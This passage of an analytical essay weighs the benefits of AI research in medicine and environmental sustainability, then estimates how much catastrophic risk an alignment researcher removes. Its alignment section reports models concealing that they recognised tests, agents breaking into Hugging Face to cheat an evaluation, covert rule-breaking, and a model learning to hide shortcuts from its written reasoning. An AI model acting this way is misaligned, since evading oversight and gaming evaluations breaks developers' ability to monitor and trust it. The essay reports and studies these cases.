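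*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) found that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, so AI caught more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms. The improvement was in invasive cancers, which matters because screening can also pick up abnormalities that would never have harmed the woman.

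The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% fewer with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The team set out to show that AI was at most 20% worse on this measure and succeeded, but did not show that AI was better. These results also don't include deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years and probably more women to compare.

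The most certain gain is in doctors' time. Earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading work for radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. The value of the saved time depends on how radiologists use it. A country short of radiologists could screen women who now wait or go unscreened.

The mammography trial used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, a product for reading breast images (Jeff Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). Transpara is a narrow system, and the trial began more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Frontier research on general systems contributed nothing essential to the software.

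### A language model in Kenyan clinics

One of the best tests so far of general AI systems in everyday care comes from Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers with a three-year diploma treat most of its patients. A tool called AI Consult sends the officers' notes to OpenAI's general model GPT-4o and warns them if a diagnosis or treatment looks wrong. The potential benefit is large, because in low- and middle-income countries about 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system.

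A first study, Korom and colleagues' *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), covered nearly 40,000 visits but was not fully randomised. Its main result was 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as reported in Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) addressed the larger question of whether patients got better. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their 9,691 patients for 14 days.

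Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the team adjusted for differences among clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. This means between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

Expert reviewers more often found the officers' diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate when the officers used the tool. The tool cost four cents per patient, less than the roughly 15 cents that patients saved on antibiotics.

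Better paperwork did not clearly lead to better health, perhaps partly because officers often did not fully follow the tool's warnings. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert, and judged its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts judged the officers' decision about whether to follow it unjustified 72% of the time. A more accurate model would not fix this by itself, although officers might come to trust a tool that was wrong less often.

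The trial may also underestimate what AI can do. Penda already audits its officers' work, so they had less room to improve than staff at a poorly run clinic. Most patients with minor illnesses recover whatever the doctor does, and Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest changes in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. GPT-4o is also far behind the best systems of late 2026.

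Unlike the mammography software, AI Consult could not exist without frontier capability research, since GPT-4o was among the most capable general models when OpenAI released it. But that research is already done, so clinics could keep using such models, and find better ways of getting staff to act on good advice, even if nobody trained a more powerful one.

### Where the bottleneck has moved

Scientists who use AI also report that when one part of their work gets faster, the rest becomes the constraint. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights*. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. According to Peter Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages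 such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking what the AI had produced. Scientists in health and the life sciences spent the largest share on checking because, as Gamble (2026) explains in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, it often requires a laboratory test in their fields. A mathematician can check a proof with software, while a biologist who wants to know if a predicted protein works has to make it.

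The survey reports the impressions of people recruited through online panels, and it may overrepresent frequent AI users. It also covers all of science, not only medicine. Its main finding is still plausible, partly because Google and Google DeepMind, which ran the survey with an MIT research group, would have had more to gain from the opposite result.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from 207,000 research sessions. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026), the company estimates that current AI could roughly double output in computational fields and that the gain could eventually reach 16 times, but that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. The 16-fold figure is a scenario, not a forecast.

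Both general and specialised AI systems contribute to these gains. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use general models for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised ones for predictions about proteins, materials and so on. But the division is not fixed. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes how Robin, a general research system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, took hours to identify a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness, a task that would normally take a team weeks or months. The candidate must now wait to be tested. Frontier research therefore probably speeds up medical science, but for now it mostly adds more ideas, which many laboratories already have in excess.

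### The compressed century and the reply to it

The leaders of AI companies expect far more than this. In his 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI would bring a "compressed 21st century", in which biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and Isomorphic, has said that AI may one day help to cure all disease. In 2025 he said that designing a drug takes ten years and that AI might cut this to months or even weeks. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, quote both forecasts and add that such optimism helps these executives to raise money. Hassabis's comparison is also misleading, because ten years is roughly how long a whole drug programme takes, including trials, and only the design stage could shrink to weeks.

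Amodei thinks a small number of very able scientists make a large share of the important discoveries, so a huge supply of equally able AI systems could multiply the number of discoveries. He also argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and it takes many patients to tell a small effect from chance. The number of patients a trial needs does fall with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs only about a quarter as many. But a large effect does not remove every delay. If a disease develops over years, it takes years to show that a drug has stopped it, and a trial of 300 people will usually miss a side effect that affects one person in 5,000.

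Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, argued the opposite in an interview with the Center for Humane Technology. She said that medical knowledge has grown enormously and there are more scientists than laboratories can support, yet the number of new treatments has stayed roughly flat. If a lack of intelligence were holding medicine back, that growth should have helped more. She also pointed out that an AI system can reason from the known laws of physics, whereas biology has to be measured. AI does well with mammograms because hospitals have huge numbers of them, with records of who turned out to have cancer. For many diseases, nobody has collected comparable data.

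Her institute campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, so she has her own reasons to doubt the promise. Approvals may also have stayed flat because researchers found the easy drugs first and each new one takes more thought than the last. Without the extra scientists, approvals might have fallen, and in that case more intelligence would help. Her point about data is harder to answer, because reasoning can't replace measurements that nobody has made.

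The disagreement is partly about whether "progress" means speed or volume. If a drug takes 12 years to develop, including four to find the target and the molecule, an AI that eliminated those four years would deliver it in eight, only 1.5 times as fast. Agrawal and colleagues report that the economist Charles Jones gets the same ratio for the whole economy. In his model, the slowest tasks hold back the rest, so automating all mental work would raise output by only 50%. A tenfold gain like the one Amodei predicts would therefore have to come mostly from running many more projects at once or from far fewer failures. Running ten times as many trials would require ten times as many willing patients and clinics, and a great deal of money.

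People who disagree about AI's abilities can still agree that validation could limit scientific progress. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) assumes that AI outperforms people at nearly every scientific task on a computer, and concludes that physical evidence, validation and institutions would then be the main constraints. In *Conjecture Machines* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind also discuss validation as the new bottleneck.

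Over the next ten years, the bottleneck argument looks stronger than Amodei's forecast. A molecule that AI designs in 2027 could reach patients by the mid-2030s if everything went well, so most new drugs before then will come from candidates already in or near trials. Screening and decision support can spread faster. Amodei's forecast may prove more accurate over a longer period, especially if AI learns to predict before human trials which drugs will fail.

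### What one month is worth

Even a small acceleration can save many lives. Suppose a therapy will avert 100,000 deaths a year, about 1% of the number that cancer causes, and a team of 500 people brings it forward by one month. The gain is

100,000 ÷ 12 ≈ 8,300 lives,

or about 17 for each member of the team. Few jobs do as much good.

Slow adoption does not necessarily reduce this figure. If doctors take five years to start using the therapy widely, but every stage happens a month sooner, the total gain is still one month of full use. If adoption has to wait for something else, such as next year's health budget, earlier approval may bring no benefit.

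Competition matters more. If an equally good rival drug would have reached the same patients one week after the team's new date, the team spares them only that week's wait, and the gain shrinks to about 1,900 lives, or four per person. If the rival would have arrived first, finishing a month earlier saves no lives, although having two drugs might still lower the price.

The calculation also assumes that the therapy works. A candidate about to enter phase 1 has a 6% chance of getting through all three phases, so the expected gain for a team that speeds one up falls to about 530 lives, or roughly one per person. That figure is an average over the few teams that will save thousands of lives and the majority that will save none.

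The 17 lives are also an average, and one more person's contribution depends on what is delaying the project. A better design model cannot bring forward the approval of a drug such as rentosertib, which already has its molecule. Someone who found the 320 patients for its trial a month sooner might bring approval forward by a month.

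## What capability advances add to environmental sustainability, after their own costs

Capability research helps the environment much as it helps patients, by giving people tools that do good once someone uses them. The difference is that the AI industry also harms the environment directly. The **net benefit** is the emissions or damage people avoid because of AI, minus the emissions AI produces and the water and materials it uses, minus any extra consumption it causes by making goods and services cheaper.

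Economists call the extra consumption that follows an efficiency gain a **rebound effect**. A self-driving taxi may use less energy per kilometre than an ordinary car, but if it is cheap enough to draw passengers away from trains, total energy use can still rise. AI also has a rebound effect. The International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Data centres still used 17% more electricity in 2025, and those focused on AI used 50% more, because more people used AI and used it for more energy-intensive tasks, such as making videos and running agents.

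The parts of the net benefit are not all measured in the same unit. A flood warning may save lives and property without reducing carbon dioxide emissions, so its benefit can't be added to the emissions saved by a more efficient cement plant.

### What the data centres emit

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, or 1.7% of the world's total. One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours. In April 2026 the IEA projected 950 TWh for 2030. In November it projected 1,000 TWh, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). If each kilowatt-hour causes 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide, the extra emissions from AI facilities in 2030 are

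(1,000 − 485) × 0.75 ≈ 386 TWh, and 386 billion kWh × 0.4 kg ≈ 155 million tonnes a year.

With the April projection and the same share for AI, the result would be about 140 million tonnes. The figure of 0.4 kg per kWh is an assumption, but a reasonable one for an average grid. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* projects that the world's power plants will keep emitting about 13,900 million tonnes a year until 2030, and Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* puts the world's electricity use in 2030 at 33,600 TWh. Dividing the emissions by the electricity use gives 0.41 kg per kWh.

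But data centres may not draw on an average mix. If coal plants supplied all the extra power, at roughly 1 kg per kilowatt-hour, the total would be near 390 million tonnes. If half came from wind and solar farms that would not otherwise exist, it would be about 77 million. Technology companies buy a great deal of renewable power, but some of those wind and solar farms would have gone ahead without them, and developers in the United States are also building gas plants next to their data centres.

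The sum also leaves out equipment manufacturing. Google's emissions rose 18% in 2025, its largest reported increase, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Most of the rise came from manufacturing chips, servers and other AI hardware. Emissions from the company's electricity fell by 3% by its own accounting, which credits it for the clean power it buys. Google's water consumption rose 34% to 10.9 billion gallons, or about 41 billion litres. The harm from this depends on where the water comes from, since a litre taken in a desert does more harm than one taken beside a large river.

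Even so, 155 million tonnes is less than half a percent of global emissions from burning fuel. AI would only have to cut emissions elsewhere by a small amount to offset it.

### Two scenarios of what AI could save

The larger of two prominent estimates comes from Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*. The lead author is the climate economist Nicholas Stern. His team concluded that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, compared with a future in which countries carry out the climate pledges they have announced. The total covers only three sectors:

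| Sector | Saving in 2035, billion tonnes a year | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.8 | Better grid management raises the output of solar and wind plants by up to 20% |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9 to 3.0 | Alternative proteins take 18% to 50% of the market, instead of 8% to 14% |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 0.5 to 0.6 | People share more rides, and the market share of electric vehicles is 25 to 28 percentage points higher |

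To get these figures, the team rated how affordable, attractive and accessible each low-carbon product would be in 2035, with and without AI. They converted the ratings into market shares using S-shaped curves, which describe how earlier technologies spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. They assumed the size of AI's effect on each rating. For food, they assumed that AI would find proteins with a better taste and texture and, in the most ambitious case, make them as cheap as meat and milk.

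That case accounts for more than half of the upper estimate, and it requires people to replace up to half of their meat and dairy within about nine years. The power figure also looks optimistic, because good forecasts can reduce the electricity a grid wastes but can't increase the hours of sunshine. Stern and colleagues left out rebound effects. They also did not publish their data, so outsiders cannot easily test how much the result depends on any one rating.

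The IEA's estimate is smaller and is based on existing tools. *AI and climate change*, part of the agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI*, estimates that wide adoption of these tools in industry, transport and buildings would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, about 4% of current emissions from fuel. The agency took savings from case studies and calculated the effect of spreading them across whole sectors. Software that adjusts heating and cooling can save around 10% of a building's energy, better routes and driving can save vehicles 5% to 10%, and a better fuel mix can make cement production over 2% more efficient.

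Both estimates are therefore scenarios that assume the tools are adopted. Nobody has measured a billion tonnes of savings, and the IEA wrote that "there is currently no momentum that could ensure the widespread adoption" of them and that their total effect in 2035 could be marginal. In its 2026 update, the IEA estimates a potential saving of about 13.5 exajoules, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption, but again warns that barriers to adoption could prevent it.

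### The assumption that decides the sign

The IEA's estimated savings are nine times the 155 million tonnes calculated above, although the two figures are for different years. For 2035, the agency expects all data centres together to emit about 350 million tonnes, or about 470 million if AI grows much faster. On these numbers, AI saves far more emissions than it causes if firms adopt the tools widely. If adoption is only a fifth of the level in the scenario, the savings fall to 280 million tonnes and AI adds to emissions overall.

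Economic growth could change the result more than the data centres do. If AI makes workers more productive, people will have more to spend, and some of what they buy will take energy to make or use. The IEA estimates that this could raise the world's energy demand in 2035 by between 0.9% and 2.6%. If emissions from fuel rose by the same percentages from their current level, that would add between 315 and 910 million tonnes. The share of the IEA's 1,400 million tonnes that people would have to achieve for AI to break even is then:

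| Costs counted in 2035 | Million tonnes | Share of the savings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, central case | 350 | 25% |
| Data centres, fastest growth | 470 | 34% |
| Data centres, central case, and a small boost to the economy | 665 | 48% |
| Data centres, central case, and a large boost to the economy | 1,260 | 90% |

The IEA warns against adding its estimates into one net figure, because they differ in scope and the growth estimate is far less certain than the one for data centres. The table is useful only for showing how much the result depends on adoption and growth. It overstates AI's emissions by counting other data-centre work, such as storing files and streaming films, but it also omits the emissions from manufacturing chips. Using cleaner energy for the additional consumption would lower the figures in the last two rows. The growth that harms the climate in this calculation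 would also make many people better off, which someone weighing AI's overall effects would want to count.

Stern and colleagues find a net saving in emissions under all their assumptions, because even their lowest estimate of the saving is twice their highest estimate of data centre emissions, which range from 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes. But their estimates of the saving assume that AI is adopted. If only half of the lowest saving appeared and data centre emissions reached the top of their range, the net saving would be zero.

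### Weak evidence, and the wrong kind of AI

Technology companies have relied on claims with much weaker support than these. Google had repeated for years that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) traced that figure to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had extrapolated it from its experience with clients.

In a report commissioned by campaign groups, the energy analyst Ketan Joshi examined 154 claims that AI reduces emissions, taken from eight prominent documents and web pages by Google, Microsoft, the IEA and Stern's team. Only 26% of the claims cited a published academic paper, 29% cited companies' own publications, and 36% cited nothing. Joshi found that 150 of them concerned what he calls traditional AI, such as software that predicts wind speeds or recognises objects in satellite images. The other four came from a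 2023 Microsoft document, and one of them was that a coding assistant helps programmers work faster. He found no case in which a general chatbot had led to a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions.

He argues that companies use the benefits of traditional AI to excuse the costs of generative AI. He cites scenarios by Schneider Electric, an energy technology company, in which generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. If that is right, society could keep most of the environmental benefits without most of the new data centres, and the net benefit of "AI" is an average across two very different technologies.

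The counts support a weaker conclusion than the headline. A claim without a citation may still be true, and a claim about one office building counts as much as one about the whole power sector. Joshi's traditional category is also broad enough to include a chatbot trained only on climate reports. He grants that some of the cited studies measured real reductions.

Kate Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, comes closest to replying to Joshi with the company's newest figures, though she does not mention him. In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (2026), she reports that nine Google products helped others avoid an estimated 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, about three times the company's own emissions. Google defines that company total itself and leaves out some of its emissions. The products include a thermostat, a solar-panel planning tool and a Google Maps feature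 that suggests routes using less fuel, so the list supports Joshi's point that the savings come mainly from narrow systems.

The estimates can also credit AI with reductions that would have happened without it. A year earlier, Google had linked its solar planning tool to 6 million tonnes of avoided emissions. Joshi read the footnotes and found that this figure covered all the emissions avoided by the rooftop panels, including panels that people would have installed without the tool. If 5% of the owners installed panels because of the tool, it avoided 300,000 tonnes, which is still 300 times the roughly 1,000 tonnes that Google says running the tool produced.

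A better reply to Joshi is that general and narrow AI are harder to separate than he suggests. The IEA says advances in generative AI are helping robots and self-driving vehicles interpret their surroundings, and general models can write the code for a narrow tool. But none of this requires ever larger models, and the benefits they might bring are a weak justification for the electricity already being used.

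### Forecasts, flood warnings and cooling

Weather forecasting is probably the clearest success of AI in environmental science. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model daily alongside its older model, which calculates the weather from the laws of physics. The centre reports that the new model was up to 20% better on some measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and used about a thousandth of the energy to produce a forecast. These improvements benefit people only when somebody acts on a forecast. The AI model also still depends on the older system to estimate the current weather, which is the starting point for each forecast.

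There is some evidence from India that people act on AI weather forecasts. In 2025 the country's agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers in 13 states to tell them, up to four weeks ahead, when the monsoon rains were likely to arrive. The forecasts combined the European centre's AI model with one from Google and more than a century of rainfall records. The date matters because seeds sown before a long dry spell may die, and that year the monsoon stalled for about three weeks on its way north, as the forecasts had indicated. In telephone surveys in two states, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions.

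The surveys had no comparison group, so they can't show how the messages affected harvests or incomes. A randomised trial by Fiona Burlig and colleagues in 250 villages in the state of Telangana gives firmer evidence that such forecasts change behaviour. Farmers who learned that the monsoon would come later than they expected planted less land, and those who learned it would come earlier spent more on seed, fertiliser and other inputs. The trial's forecast did not come from the new AI models, so much of the value may lie in getting any good forecast to farmers, with AI making forecasts more accurate and available in more places.

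Google's Flood Hub predicts river floods up to five days ahead in more than 80 countries, according to Stern and colleagues. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google found that the method's five-day forecasts were about as reliable as the leading global system's same-day estimates. The forecasts help most on rivers without gauges, many of them in poor countries. Stern's team says floods cause $50 billion of damage a year, but a warning reduces that damage only if it reaches people who have somewhere to go and a way to move their animals and belongings.

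The most direct measurements of energy saved come from cooling systems. In live tests at two commercial sites, researchers from Google DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane let an AI system control the cooling and reported energy savings of about 9% and 13%, close to the IEA's figure of 10%. At 10%, a very large site that uses 10 million kilowatt-hours a year on cooling would save 1 million, or about 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. About 386,000 such sites would need to save that much to offset the extra electricity that AI facilities will use in 2030.

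DeepMind reported in 2019 that its forecasts had raised the value of wind energy by roughly 20%. The gain was financial, because wind farm operators earn more for power they can commit to deliver in advance. The effect on emissions is indirect and would come mostly from investors building more wind farms or grid operators keeping fewer fossil-fuel plants on standby.

All of these are narrow systems that need little computing power compared with a frontier model. That computing hardly changes their net effect on the environment, so the large totals for data centres are mostly irrelevant to a researcher working on one of them.

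### Whether skill or adoption is the scarce factor

In an IEA survey, energy companies most often said that a lack of digital skills among their staff kept them from using AI. Between 2018 and 2024, AI specialists' share of the workforce was on average 40% smaller at utilities and at mining, oil and gas companies than in fields like finance and education. Companies also mentioned limited knowledge of what AI could do for them, worries about data protection, and cost. Policies that open up the data AI tools depend on cover only 10% of the world's electricity use.

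Engineers who can make an existing method work with a utility's old sensors and cautious managers are harder to find than better methods. A researcher who moves from an AI company to a grid operator may therefore do more for the climate than one who stays to build a stronger general model. That model will probably add to electricity demand whether or not any grid operator uses it.

Policy is the tighter limit in other cases. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind and solar farms, batteries and large users of power, are waiting for a grid connection. The IEA calculates that existing grids could take 1,200 to 1,600 gigawatts of them. More than half of that would come from contracts that connect projects sooner if they accept occasional limits on their grid use, which regulators can allow without any advance in AI. Better software could help with much of the rest, for example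 by calculating from the weather how much current a power line can safely carry, but regulators would have to approve that too.

The best argument for improving AI's research skill is that it could lead to new inventions. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. AI may find better materials for batteries and solar cells, and a DeepMind system has already proposed more than two million crystal structures. As with new drugs, though, someone has to make each material, test it and find a way to manufacture it cheaply. Few materials that AI proposes now will cut emissions much within ten years, although the later gains could be large.

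The total emissions that control software saves depend on how much it saves at each plant and how many plants use it. Suppose a cement plant emits 250,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from its fuel, and the software saves 2% of that, or 5,000 tonnes. An engineer who gets the software running a year earlier at ten such plants saves 50,000 tonnes. A researcher who improves the software so that it saves 2.1% adds 250 tonnes per plant each year, and would need 200 plants to use it for a year to match the engineer. If 2,000 plants used it for a year, the researcher would save ten times as much as the engineer, but someone would first have to persuade their operators to install it.

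## How much catastrophic risk one more alignment researcher removes

A team that brings a therapy forward by a month can put a rough number on its effect. An alignment researcher can attempt the same by multiplying four quantities:

expected lives saved = *P* × *S* × *M* × *L*

*P* is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, and *S* is the share of that probability that alignment research as a whole removes. *M* is the share of this reduction one more researcher contributes, and *L* is the number of lives at stake. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people counts as ten lives. Nobody has measured *P* or *S*, and a tenfold error in either changes the answer tenfold.

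### How likely a catastrophe is

The newest expert estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

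The experts also gave estimates for two imagined futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median estimates for 2100 of 2% in the slow future and 10% in the rapid one. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt.

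Forecasters have tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median forecast of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. By November 2026, mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. These misses are a reason to give more weight to the rapid future, though not evidence that rapid progress would be more dangerous than the panel thinks.

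In September 2026 the institute put a similar question to four leading AI models. Their median answer was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, and the answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Two months earlier, one AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. But a benchmark can only score questions whose answers are already known, and skill at those may not carry over to forecasts for 2100. The models also learned from the same disputed writing about AI risk, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

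Researchers who had published AI papers gave similar figures in a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. Their median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, was 5%. The mean was 9% because a minority gave very high estimates.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects objections to that survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part. He pointed out that some questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and he doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risk carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions included no mechanism by which people would die out. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is worth knowing whether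 most researchers consider the risk a concern.

Dietterich's first point lowers the estimate modestly. If such machines have an 80% chance of ever arriving, a 5% risk becomes 4%. His second point is more serious because a guess made in a minute may be wrong by any amount.

More careful thought doesn't produce agreement either. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that weeks of discussion barely moved either side. The worried group's median risk estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, a ratio of about 170. The two groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, so a good part of their dispute was about timing.

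| Who gave the estimate | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI authors, 2023 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, if machines outperform people at everything | 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 5% |
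| Four AI models, 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe on that scale by 2100 | 12.3% |
| Worried group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |

Some leaders of AI companies give even higher estimates. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance things would go very badly, although the institute treats this as an estimate of extinction.

The rows measure different outcomes. A catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity causes a tenth as many deaths as extinction. Many AI authors may have had in mind an outcome in which humanity permanently loses power but nobody dies. The 2023 debate's definition covered only human extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so an AI takeover that left a large economy running would not have counted. Multiplying a percentage from one row by the world's population therefore adds an assumption about how many people die.

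### Whether alignment research works

The second factor, *S*, depends first on how much of the danger comes from misalignment. In October 2026, a *Lancet* commission listed 17 threats to health. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, reports that two of them, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, could wipe out humanity this century. An AI system that helps a terrorist is doing what its user intends, so alignment methods help only so far as they also train models to refuse such requests. If half of *P* comes from misuse that alignment research cannot reduce, the field has to remove a fifth of the remaining risk to cut the total by a tenth.

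There is good evidence that researchers can detect some kinds of misalignment in current models. A working language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, called activations, which people cannot read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe these numbers in words and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Descriptions that omit too much lead to poor reconstructions, so the training favours informative ones.

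Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. AI agents equipped with the method also did better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

Activations can also expose **reward hacking**, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task properly. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and small detectors that pick it up while the model runs. Goodfire sells tools for inspecting models, so outside tests of its detectors would be stronger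 evidence than its own.

Showing that researchers can remove a bad tendency is harder than showing that they can find one. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4% of test cases after they trained a model to reason about rules against deceiving people. But the model also became more likely to notice that it was being tested, which may explain some of the improvement.

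Penalties meant to correct a model's behaviour can backfire. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, so anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had trained the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, which made it harder to supervise. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

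The episode is evidence for both sides. A plausible remedy did harm, but Google's researchers noticed, and other developers can now avoid the same error. The researchers noticed only because they had a way to detect shortcuts that the model left out of its reasoning.

That kind of detection is becoming more important. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models changed priorities during 2026. For years the team had tried to fully understand neural networks by breaking them down into parts that people can interpret. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Anthropic's newest models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading that reasoning catches less. Another is that models have misbehaved in the real world,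 and someone has to find out why.

A pessimist can read this as an admission that the ambitious programme was not working. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Smith described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. An optimist can reply that less demanding methods are now good enough to use. Anthropic is building monitors for its products on tools that translate activations into text, although Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

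The evidence supports the view that alignment research produces real results on today's models but has no method anyone should trust with a much more capable one. It does not give a value for *S*, because every result above concerns a particular behaviour, and nobody knows how much the chance of a catastrophe falls when that behaviour becomes rarer. A tenth is a fairly optimistic guess, and a hundredth is pessimistic. *S* could also be negative if, because its monitors seem to work, a company releases a system it should have held back, or if alignment work speeds up capabilities.

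### How many researchers there are, and what another one adds

Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the field, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. Growth of 20% to 25% since then would bring the technical total to between 700 and 800. He counted mainly by organisation, so he probably missed many academics and company staff who spend part of their time on AI safety.

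The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University used a broader definition of safety research, which covered about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022. If 2% of AI authors also worked on safety, the field would be larger, at more than 2,000 people. The 2,000 used below is therefore a generous count of the people doing this work now, and a reasonable guess at how many will do it over the next decade or two.

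Dividing the field's total effect by 2,000 gives the average effect per person, but a newcomer's marginal effect is probably smaller. If 1,000 researchers have a 10% chance of averting a disaster, the first 500 alone would probably have had much more than a 5% chance. If so, the second 500 added much less than 5 percentage points, and the 1,001st researcher would add less than the average member of that second group.

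One simple model assumes that every doubling of the field removes the same amount of risk. Going from one researcher to 2,000 takes 11 doublings. The next researcher adds only about 0.07% of a doubling. Under this model the ratio of the marginal effect to the average effect is

1 ÷ ln(2,000) ≈ 0.13,

so a newcomer contributes about an eighth of the average.

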